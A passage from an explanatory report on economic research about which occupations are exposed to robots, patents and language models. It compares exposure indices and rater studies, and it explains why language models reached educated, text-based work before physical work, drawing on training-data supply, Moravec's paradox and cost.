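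They disagree with Webb about how robot exposure varies with pay. AI exposure rose with pay in both countries, but British robot exposure peaked in the middle of the wage distribution, whereas Webb's fell as pay rose. This may be because of how the researchers chose robot patents. Their published list of title keywords includes "system", "computer" and "sensor" as well as "robot", so it picks up many patents that have nothing to do with robots. The British robot curve is rather like Webb's curve for software, as expected from a set that contains a lot of ordinary computing.

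Scientists, engineers, media workers and customer service staff were much more exposed to AI than to robots. Administrative and secretarial workers were among the least exposed to either technology, but ratings of exposure to language models put clerical jobs near the top. The education gradient therefore has the same sign for machine-learning patents and language models, but partly different jobs produce it. A researcher who used the patent scores to predict which office jobs ChatGPT would affect first would have been wrong about secretaries.

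Lábaj and colleagues also studied changes in total pay in each occupation and industry between 2012 and 2022. With all their controls, 10% more exposure to robot patents was associated with about 0.27 percentage points less growth in total pay over five years, and 10% more exposure to AI patents with about 0.43 points less. The evidence for both is weak, since the estimates are about 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors from zero. In a model that included both technologies, demand shifted towards graduates where robot exposure was high and away from them where AI exposure was high. That result rests on 152 observations and disappears when they test either technology alone. The researchers present all these findings as correlations and do not claim to show cause.

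### Patents and occupations since 1850

Liu and colleagues applied the patent method to a much longer period. The US government's dictionary of occupations starts in 1939, so no task lists were available for earlier decades. They asked a language model with web search to write lists for every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 tasks per occupation and 84,393 entries in all. They could check the lists against official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010, and the lists matched the descriptions of the same occupations far more closely than those of randomly chosen other jobs.

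Earlier decades have no such check. Kerr worries that the language model may project today's idea of a job onto the past, and notes that lists from different models differ most for the nineteenth century. Liu and colleagues base most of their conclusions on the years after 1910, partly because the census classified occupations inconsistently before then.

They then compared the lists with patents from 1836 onwards, representing the meaning of the texts as numbers, much as the British researchers did. A patent counts as related to a task if their similarity is in the top 5% for that period. A task's exposure is the share of patents issued over the next ten or twenty years that are related to it, so if 80 of 1,000 new patents are related, the exposure is 0.08. Because the cut-off is reset for each decade, the scores show which tasks inventions were closest to, but not how fast technology was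 advancing.

Many of the matches are easy to recognise. The refrigerator matches ice dealers, and the cylinder machine for making window glass matches glassworkers. According to a 1934 account, wages for glass blowers and gatherers fell by 40% as that machine spread. A late-twentieth-century patent for managing money across several accounts matches accountants and financial officers. Chemical and pharmaceutical inventions produced a great many patents but match few tasks.

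Even with good matches between patents and tasks, a correlation between exposure and falling employment could mislead. Inventors may target jobs where workers are scarce or expensive, and employment in those jobs might have changed anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore built an instrument, a predictor of exposure that should be unrelated to conditions in the exposed jobs. They used breakthrough patents in one field to predict how many patents would follow in other fields five to twenty years later. For example, advances in information storage led to new computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s. The instrument combines these predictions with how closely each field's patents had resembled each task in the previous decade.

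The instrument is valid only if the original breakthroughs were unrelated to the jobs affected later. It would fail if, for example, a shortage of clerks had prompted both the storage and the computing inventions. The estimates using the instrument were nearly the same as the simple correlations, which suggests that inventors' targeting of particular jobs did not distort the correlations much.

An increase of one standard deviation in mean exposure was associated with employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the next decade and 21 to 24 points lower over twenty years. For a given mean, the same increase in concentration was associated with growth 6 to 7 points higher over the next decade. The effects are smaller in comparisons of occupations within the same industry after 1910, at about 8 points lower for mean exposure and 4.5 points higher for concentration over ten years.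 Occupations grow and shrink for many other reasons. The standard deviation of their growth is about 75% per decade, and the model explains less than 7% of the variation.

The concentration result is the less robust of the two, because the estimate drops sharply and loses precision when Liu and colleagues control for how much manual and cognitive work each job initially involved. They found little effect of either measure between 1880 and 1920.

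### A century that favoured educated work

Liu and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much technology alone would have changed each occupation's share of employment, then grouped the occupations by education and pay. The table gives the gap in growth between groups, in percentage points a year. "Middle-skill" here means production, transport and construction jobs.

| Gap in employment growth | 1910–1960 | 1950–1990 | 1980–2020 |
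|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth over least educated: actual | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Due to technology | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Low-skill services over middle-skill: actual | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Due to technology | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| High-skill over middle-skill: actual | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Due to technology | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Technology moved employment towards more educated occupations in every period, which agrees with the robot studies and extends their finding back to 1910. The share of jobs in mid-level occupations also fell from the start, but much faster after 1980, when technology explains well over half of the fall. The two patterns are compatible because low-skill services such as cleaning involve little that inventors had worked on, so the least educated workers lost ground mostly in factories, on farms and in transport.

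The same calculations show technology moving employment towards occupations with more women, by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1910 and 2020, roughly half of the actual shift. The losses did not fall only on newcomers who chose other careers. When Liu and colleagues followed age groups over ten years, mean exposure lowered employment growth by about 2 percentage points for people who started aged 16 to 25, 7 for those aged 26 to 45 and 11 for those aged 46 to 65. (These figures leave concentration out of the model. With it included, the differences between age groups are smaller.)

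### When exposure began to hurt cognitive work

The finding most relevant to the later reversal is that the link between the exposure of cognitive tasks and employment growth turned from positive to negative. Between 1910 and 1970, occupations whose cognitive tasks were close to new patents grew faster than others, with an estimated coefficient of +5.3 over ten years. Between 1960 and 2020, the coefficient was −1.3, compared with −2.6 for manual tasks. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout the century. Exposure of interpersonal tasks, such as dealing with clients, had no clear effect in either period.

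Liu and colleagues attribute the change to computers. A mechanical calculator made an accountant faster and so more worth hiring, but software could do some of the accountant's work by itself, probably the routine part. The two periods, 1950–1990 and 1980–2020, overlap by a decade, so the estimates don't show exactly when the change happened, but it clearly came long before modern AI. The technology-driven advantage of educated occupations also shrank between the two periods, from 1.2 to 0.9 points a year.

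Patents had been moving closer to cognitive work since the mid-1980s, mainly because of software, but manual tasks were still the most exposed type in 2010, when the series ends. This is consistent with Webb, because AI patents were a small part of all patents, and the rest still covered pumps, vehicles and machine tools. The studies suggest that the reversal came in stages. Computers first made exposure harmful rather than helpful for some office work, mostly in the middle of the pay scale. Machine-learning patents then reached better-paid jobs.

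### What patents miss

Patents don't cover every invention, and the gap is probably larger for language models than for robots because companies often keep software secret or give it away. A welding robot's patent mentions welding, but a patent for a better way to train neural networks doesn't describe any job, so text matching would record almost no exposure from it, even if the resulting model could draft contracts. The method therefore suits inventions built for one purpose and would tend to understate the reach of general ones.

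Timing is another problem because firms may take decades to adopt a patented invention, and the effects that Liu and colleagues estimate keep growing for about fifty years. The British scores also weight every patent equally, so a trivial improvement counts as much as a breakthrough.

Similar wording in a patent and a job description doesn't prove that the machine replaces workers. Liu and colleagues matched a 1915 calculating machine to accountants who prepare balance sheets, and an aircraft patent to mechanics who diagnose faults, but they think both inventions could have helped those workers. The evidence is stronger for cognitive tasks, where the same kind of match went with growing employment in the first half of the century and shrinking employment in the second.

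Some of the biggest threats to a job don't appear in its task list. Kerr notes that coal miners' prospects depend less on mining machinery than on cheaper solar panels and batteries, which resemble nothing a miner does. He also doubts that anyone studying smartphones in the mid-2000s would have predicted that their largest effect on work would be ride-hailing.

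## Ratings of what language models can do

Patents describe inventions built for a purpose, so they are little help in judging a general model that can both draft a contract and debug a program. To measure exposure to language models, researchers have mostly rated whether a model could speed up each work task. The ratings have come from people at OpenAI, contractors and language models themselves. More recently, a group at MIT had models attempt the tasks and asked experienced workers whether the results were good enough to use.

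Nearly all of these studies find that exposure rises with education, but their ratings of how much work is exposed are much less consistent. In the MIT tests, models did no better on educated people's jobs than on others, which suggests that the gradient exists because those jobs contain more text.

### The beta score

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality that the recipient of the work would notice or care about. Raters imagined an average worker with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model, which could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year. They gave each task one of four labels.

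| Label | Meaning | Credit in the beta score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of contact in person | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone, through a chat window, halves the time | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone doesn't, but software that someone could easily build on it would | 0.5 |
| E3 | The model plus a system that reads and makes images would | 0.5 |

Translating, editing and writing code are rated E1. Searching a company's own records is E2 because somebody would have to connect the model to them. Prescribing an antihistamine is also E2 because a doctor still has to make the decision. The researchers merged E3 into E2 for their analysis.

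An occupation's beta score is the average credit across its tasks. Two other scores use the same labels. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks, and zeta gives the E2 tasks full credit. Beta is always halfway between them.

Survey researchers have the highest beta score in the human ratings, at 84.4%, with an alpha of 75.0%. Those figures fit a list of 16 equally weighted tasks, of which raters labelled 12 E1, three E2 and one E0:

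alpha = 12 / 16 = 0.750

beta = (12 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.844

zeta = (12 + 3) / 16 = 0.938

If a survey researcher's 16 tasks took equal time and the tools exactly halved the time for each task they sped up, the researcher would save 37.5% of the week with the chatbot alone and 47% with the extra software.

Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings, one from people and one from an early version of GPT-4. They labelled many items in the human set themselves, including those that clearly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. These raters knew the models well but often knew little about the jobs. They mostly rated general work activities that several occupations share, without seeing which occupations those were. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier at a counter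 and an online merchant at a computer. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on the beta label for 66% of items, with a correlation of 0.59. They agreed on 81% when judging only whether a chatbot alone could speed up the task (E1), but the correlation was just 0.22. Each set of ratings put about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed on how many tasks belonged in E1, but much less on which ones. Their average scores for whole occupations were closer.

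The study estimates that 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures depend on giving half credit to E2 tasks, which are exposed only with additional software. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but 49% do if E2 tasks get full credit.

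### A peak at the bachelor's level

The table gives average scores by the education that an occupation typically requires for entry.

| Typical education for entry | Workers (millions) | People: alpha | People: beta | GPT-4: alpha | GPT-4: beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | 36.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| High school diploma | 67.0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Postsecondary certificate | 9.6 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
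| Some college, no degree | 2.9 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Associate's degree | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | 71.7 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Master's degree | 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

In the human ratings, beta peaks at the bachelor's level and is slightly lower above it. GPT-4's ratings fall somewhat faster above the bachelor's level, and they are highest among the few occupations that require some college but no degree. O*NET's job zones, which group occupations by the education, experience and training they need, show a similar pattern. The average human beta is 0.06, 0.16, 0.26, 0.47 and 0.43, going from the zone that needs the least preparation to the one that needs the most. About 35% of workers in the fourth zone are in occupations with a beta above one half, compared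 with 26% in the fifth.

The dip at the top concerns few workers, as only 8.5 million are in occupations that normally require more than a bachelor's degree. Many people with a master's degree work in jobs that don't require one. The dip may come partly from professions such as medicine that combine long study with physical work. Eloundou and colleagues also found that occupations that rely on writing and programming scored higher and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower, probably because of how raters saw the models of the time.

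Exposure does not rise with every kind of training. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have an average human beta of 0.04, the lowest of any training route. Their median pay is about $56,000. Jobs that need only short on-the-job training have a higher average human beta, 0.21, and a lower median pay, about $33,000.

The size of the gradient depends on how much credit E2 tasks receive. The next table shows the gap between bachelor's-level and high-school-level occupations at each level of credit.

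| Credit for E2 tasks | Gap in people's ratings | Gap in GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 (beta) | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1 (zeta) | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The two sets of raters seem to agree almost perfectly when tasks that need additional software get the usual half credit, but their underlying ratings differ. GPT-4 rated a chatbot alone as hardly more useful in graduate jobs than in high-school ones, and nearly all of the education gradient in its ratings came from software that nobody had yet built.

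Even so, the positive gradient was new for this kind of study. The 2018 ratings by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock covered a very similar list of work activities but barely varied with pay. The raters were different, but the larger change was that they were now asked about language models instead of machine learning in general. In a regression that included several earlier measures, occupations with higher scores from Frey and Osborne or higher robot exposure in Webb's patent-based measure had lower exposure to language models.

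### Newer ratings

The beta scores date from early 2023, and economists still use them in studies of employment. In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues re-rated every O*NET task with seven newer open-weight models. The models rated each task's exposure to a system that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no custom link to the company's data. They had to split each task into two to five parts and base the label on whichever part takes up most of the time, so a small step that AI can speed up can't make a whole task count as exposed.

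Some versions of the index gave the models news and research passages about each task. Some also adjusted the scores towards observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of which tasks people use its models for at work.

Fewer workers are exposed under the adjusted index than under the 2023 ratings if E2 tasks get half credit, and more are exposed if only E1 tasks count. Part of the increase in E1 probably comes from features that are now standard. For example, the 2026 system can look up current facts on the web by itself, which required extra software under the 2023 rules. The lower count at half credit isn't evidence that AI has become less capable, because the adjustment lowers scores. Only 7.6% of the tasks that the researchers could match to Anthropic's data had any recorded use.

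Both the extra context and the adjustment moved exposure towards better-paid occupations, especially in law, finance and analysis. The adjustment had the stronger effect but reflects one company's customers, so the evidence for a steeper gradient is weaker than the two results together suggest. Neither result is evidence that the gradient is fading.

An occupation's score can also hide differences among its jobs and changes over time. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to extract the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and rate their exposure. Senior positions scored higher than junior and intermediate ones. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered, as employers changed which jobs they advertised and which tasks they listed.

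### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans avoid the question of time saved. They start from the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for each occupation, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, adapt the method to robots and explain how it works. People rate how closely an area of AI, such as language modelling, relates to each ability. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on abilities that matter more in the job and that the job demands at a higher level:

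occupation score = Σ (relatedness × importance × level) / Σ (importance × level)

Suppose that language modelling has a relatedness of 0.9 to written comprehension and 0.1 to manual dexterity, and that jobs need only these two abilities. Each ability is weighted by its importance to the job times the level required. If a lawyer's weights are 0.8 for comprehension and 0.1 for dexterity, the lawyer scores (0.72 + 0.01) / 0.9 = 0.81. A roofer with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 scores (0.18 + 0.07) / 0.9 = 0.28. The researchers then standardise the scores, so that zero is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

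The language-modelling index rises with pay and required education. It is highest for computing and mathematical occupations (1.45), law (1.39) and business and finance (1.19), and lowest for construction (−1.33) and for cleaning and grounds maintenance (−1.12). An advantage of the method is that nobody has to guess what software will exist. But the abilities a job requires do not show whether a model can do its tasks. Teachers score high because they need to speak and explain things well, whether or not a model could run a classroom.

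Office and administrative work scores 0.69 in this index, below management and teaching. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, rates tasks and puts clerical occupations at the top. Its most exposed category contains 3.3% of the world's jobs, including 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6% for women and 3.5% for men. The gap is largely because women hold many of the clerical jobs.

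Clerical work complicates the education gradient in rich countries because most of it doesn't require a degree. Clerical jobs may help explain why GPT-4 gave high exposure scores to jobs that ask for some college but no degree, a category that includes bookkeeping clerks in official American statistics.

About one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure in the ILO's index. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. In a country where few people have office jobs, those who do are probably among the better educated, so a high exposure score for clerical work could make the education gradient steeper there.

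### Nine raters in Britain

Most of these ratings come from one model or one small group of people. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, tested how much the choice of rater matters. Nine models from three companies rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, in each of 25 broad British occupation groups. An activity counted as exposed if the time saving was at least a quarter, instead of a half. Each model split its answer across the four labels, so it could rate problem-solving, for example, as partly exposed. The researchers then weighted the activities for each of 5,784 surveyed workers by how important the worker said each activity was in their job.

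They ranked the workers by exposure, with 100 as the most exposed, and averaged the ranks by skill group:

| Skill group | Average percentile | Range across the nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher managers, professionals, technicians | 69 | 67–72 |
| Lower managers, associate professionals, clerical staff | 65 | 62–68 |
| Skilled trades, personal services, sales | 29 | 27–31 |
| Machine operatives, elementary and customer service jobs | 14 | 12–15 |

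The top two groups are only four points apart in exposure, and two of the nine raters reversed their order, but the third group is 37 points below the second. The main divide is between people who work mostly with documents and people who don't.

Because the survey recorded each person's own tasks and qualifications, Henseke and colleagues could also compare people within the same occupation, which a single score per occupation doesn't allow. Graduates ranked 25 points above workers whose highest qualification was from secondary school, who in turn ranked 12 points above workers with less than that. But graduates ranked only 2.7 points above less educated colleagues in the same detailed occupation, so most of the gradient comes from which occupations educated people hold. The survey's 44 activities cover only about a third of working time, though, so it could miss some differences between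 colleagues.

The index has a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and −0.47 with Webb's robot exposure. Its correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores is about 0.76 for the human ratings and 0.75 for GPT-4's ratings.

The nine raters agreed quite well on the order of jobs, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but disagreed widely about how high the scores should be. With the same instructions and the same workers, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% for one model and 38% for another. Two versions of Google's model differed about as much as models from different companies. When the researchers raised the threshold from a quarter of the time to a half, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the order hardly changed.

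The percentage of jobs rated highly exposed therefore depends heavily on the rater, but the education gradient varies much less between raters. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. All nine models learned from similar text, probably including articles about which jobs AI will change, so they could share the same mistakes. It is reassuring that the index predicts which workers say they use AI. In a random pair of one user and one non-user, the user has the higher score about 72% of the time.

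### Models as judges

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found a similar pattern when language models graded the quality of AI answers. Experienced workers had scored a large set of answers to work tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 automated judges, each a language model with a particular prompt and settings, on about 4,500 of these scores.

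They explain the problem with five draft case summaries. If a paralegal scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model has ranked them in the same order as the paralegal. But the paralegal would accept three summaries and the model none.

The real judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% of the answers, depending on the judge, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, the harshest judge, accepted most answers in 0.3% of occupations, while the workers did so in 68.7%. A judge's average score is easy to correct with some human ratings, but even corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings.

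The judges were also not very accurate at ordering answers. All 33 did better than chance at telling which of two answers a worker preferred, but the median judge was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that was trained on workers' ratings and looked only at the words in the answers reached 64%.

Judges that ranked individual answers well were no better than other judges at matching workers' average scores for occupations, and the education gradient depends on the order of occupations. The audit can't show whether the judges or the workers were at fault, because only one worker rated each answer, and when Lyu and Thompson split the ratings for each occupation in half, the two halves barely agreed. Judging an answer is also harder than judging whether a task involves text, so exposure ratings may well be more reliable than these grades, but nobody has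 checked them against workers in the same way.

### What workers accepted

The worker scores in that audit come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which measured performance directly. The researchers first asked GPT-4 which O*NET tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%, a much lower threshold than the beta score's, and 62.6% of tasks met it. A newer model then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it.

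The researchers gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. Quality checks left 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks. Workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The best models of late 2025 reached about 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

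The rate of acceptance varied surprisingly little between kinds of work, and the pattern runs against the education gradient.

| Job family | Answers accepted | Average length of task (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
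| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Models did best on the text tasks of mechanics and builders, such as writing up a repair, and worst on those of lawyers. Part of the gap exists because tasks in graduate jobs take longer. Across all the data, a task that takes ten times as long has an acceptance rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. By that estimate, length would account for roughly 8 points of the 12-point gap between healthcare support and computing. Each occupation's own workers did the rating, so lawyers' ratings may also be lower because their standards are stricter.

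The positive gradient must therefore have another source. To calculate the share of a job family's tasks that models can complete without human edits, Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks that passed the 10% screen by the share of answers that workers accepted. The share passing the screen varies about fivefold across job families, while the acceptance rate ranges only from 49.8% to 69.0%. In the table, the screen shares for construction and computing are calculated from the other two columns.

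| Job family | Tasks that passed the screen | Answers accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | about 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Computing and mathematics | about 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

Legal work shows why exposure to language models should be measured separately from the share of tasks they complete. Felten, Raj and Seamans' index ranks law as the second most exposed of 22 job families because it involves so much reading and writing. Law ranks tenth on tasks completed because workers rejected half of the models' answers. The two rankings are otherwise very close, with a correlation of 0.91, so the amount of text in a job predicts most of its ranking on tasks completed.

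The screen is a rating by GPT-4, so it has the same uncertainty about levels that the British index revealed. Every test also put the necessary information in the prompt and kept answers under 700 words. A real legal task may involve finding the relevant documents first, or several rounds of questions with a client, so 42% is probably too high for the models in the sample, though those models are more than a year old.

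Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. If the trend continued, models would complete 88% to 97% of these text tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030. In the limiting case where workers accepted every answer, the share of tasks completed would rise from 42% to 85% in law but only from 12% to about 18% in construction. Further improvement would then make the education gradient steeper, even though current models do better on the paperwork of less educated workers.

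## Why language models reached educated work first

Language models reached educated work first partly because machines can now learn tasks that nobody could program, but that alone doesn't explain why software learned to draft contracts before robots learned to clean kitchens. The best explanation for that order is the supply of training data. Low distribution costs help explain how fast the software spread. The exposure ratings also contribute to the positive education gradient, because they give physical tasks scores close to zero and graduates do less physical work. The gradient can't come from graduate work being easier for the models, because workers accepted the models' answers to mechanics' paperwork more often than their answers to legal tasks.

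### From written rules to learned examples

Before machine learning, programmers had to spell out every step a computer took, so they could automate only tasks whose steps someone could explain. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this limit "Polanyi's paradox", after Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Payroll software arrived decades ago because tax law states how to calculate deductions. Nobody could write similar rules for turning down a request from a valued client. A program could put the client's name into a template, but a manager judges how firm to be and what to leave unsaid, and few managers could explain how they do it. Graduates did much of this work, which protected them from automation.

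A model that learns from examples doesn't need a stated rule. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the training software gives a language model the beginning of a passage and has it predict what comes next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real continuation. It can cut one passage at many points, so a single letter yields many examples. After training on enough letters to clients, the model can write a tactful one without being given a definition of tact.

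Developers also train models by scoring their attempts. To do this, they only need to recognise a correct result, which is often much easier than explaining how to produce one. For example, a senior lawyer can usually spot a weak argument without being able to write instructions for making a strong one.

The timing fits this explanation, since Webb's patent scores for machine learning already rose with pay in 2019. But Polanyi's paradox also covers work that needs no degree. His examples included recognising a face and riding a bicycle. A hotel cleaner can't write down how to straighten a duvet, just as a lawyer can't write down how to persuade a judge. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed cleaning and truck driving as non-routine, along with legal writing. Learning from examples can't be the whole explanation, because robots did not start making hotel beds at about the same time as software started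 drafting contracts.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underrate how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard mostly because their ancestors had little time to get good at it.

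Schools mostly teach what people find hard, such as reading contracts or solving equations. People can learn to carry a tray through a crowded room without a degree. Qualifications and pay are therefore a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine. If Moravec was right, machines should be able to do some highly paid work before much of the work that almost anyone can do.

His observation now holds less well for some skills than for others. Perception has become much easier, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on trained models, notes that captioned images from the web help a robot identify a cup and locate it. Walking has become easier too. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had a digital copy of its robot try to walk millions of times in a physics simulator, with automatic feedback on each attempt.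 The simulator provided years of practice in a few hours, and a physical robot running the resulting model could walk too.

Work with the hands is still hard to automate. Moravec's explanation is that skills that evolved earlier are harder to reproduce. Animals walked long before any of them had dexterous hands, so walking should be harder to reproduce than dexterity, but dexterity has proved harder. The supply of training data predicts that order better.

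### Records of text and records of hands

Potter reports that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and that the largest models now use tens of trillions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, notes that people had already written this text for their own purposes, so developers didn't have to run a physical machine to create each sentence.

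Much of the text used to train language models probably came from educated people at work, because many of them produce documents. A lawyer's finished contract can itself serve as a training example, while a plumber's repair leaves only an invoice that a model could train on.

Robots need video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement. Developers often collect it by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the position of every joint. Each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), these recordings often include hesitation and failures. Rare accidents, which a robot would need to learn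 to recover from, are especially hard to capture.

Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data.

Goldberg also explains why simulation and online video don't work well as substitutes when robots have to handle objects. Simulation is good enough for robots that walk or fly, but gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get slightly wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many clips of people cooking or folding laundry, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

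Web data still helps robots in other ways, such as teaching them what a cup is, though not how hard to grip it. *Physical AI* describes a model called π0.5 that learned from both web and robot data. When its developers left out the web data, it did about as well on familiar household tasks but worse with new kinds of objects.

Companies have since begun to narrow the gap by recording people. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"; Yi, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to sew with cameras strapped to their heads. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years, with up to 600,000 participants. The chip maker NVIDIA has a million hours of human demonstrations with head and hand tracking, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*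 (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the company has published a tenth of them. Generalist AI trained *GEN-1*, a robot model released in April 2026, on half a million hours of real-world data.

Dividing these hours by 8,760, the number in a year, puts them on Goldberg's scale.

| Data | Approximate years |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 100,000 |
| Video on YouTube | 35,000 |
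| JD.com's planned video of people | 1,140 |
| NVIDIA's recordings of people | 114 |
| Training data for GEN-1 | 57 |
| Largest teleoperated robot dataset, August 2025 | 1 |

The newer figures overstate the progress somewhat, because an hour of video of human hands is less useful for training a robot than an hour of the robot's own movements. O'Shei notes that video leaves out joint torques and touch, and that a robot's wrist or gripper has different limits from a human hand. Human video still seems to help. Yi reports that NVIDIA used more than 400,000 hours of it for its GR00T 2 model, and that progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

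Some developers think the shortage of robot data is already over. In November 2025, when Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of data, it published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company later reported that each of GEN-1's results took only about an hour of robot data, but also that the model does not solve every task. If data is no longer the main limit, that change came years after language models had learned to write from existing text, so differences in available data could still explain why AI reached writing before physical work.

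The best evidence for the data explanation is the list of physical jobs that machines have reached. Driverless taxis and parcel sorters collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Few taxi drivers or parcel sorters need a degree, so machines did reach less educated work where records of it were plentiful. (Both Ambi and the taxi company Waymo also rely on conventional engineering, so data was not the only ingredient.)

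The data explanation overlaps with Moravec's, because the difficulty of the physical world is part of the reason robot data is scarce. Contact between objects is very hard to simulate. If people had recorded their hand movements as extensively as they wrote things down, robots might have reached kitchens much sooner, but physical mistakes such as dropping a glass would still be harder to correct than mistakes in writing.

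### Cheap copies and installed machines

Office workers can start using a language model almost immediately because they already have computers. But a robot has to be built, delivered and fitted into a particular workplace. Sartor and colleagues note that installing and integrating a robot, and finding people who can program and maintain it, are major barriers compared with its price.

Suppose a tool would save each of 10,000 businesses £4,000 a year in labour. If the tool is software costing £300 a year, each business recovers that cost in about a month. If it is a robot costing £60,000 to buy and install, recovering the cost takes 15 years, and the ten-thousandth installation costs nearly as much as the first.

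Cost explains the speed of adoption better than it explains the gradient. Spreadsheets were also cheap to copy, and they spread through offices in the 1980s without taking over legal writing or management. Cheap distribution had favoured desk work for decades before exposure began to rise with education, so something else must have changed. The exposure ratings also do not account for cost, because Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a model could halve the time a task takes.

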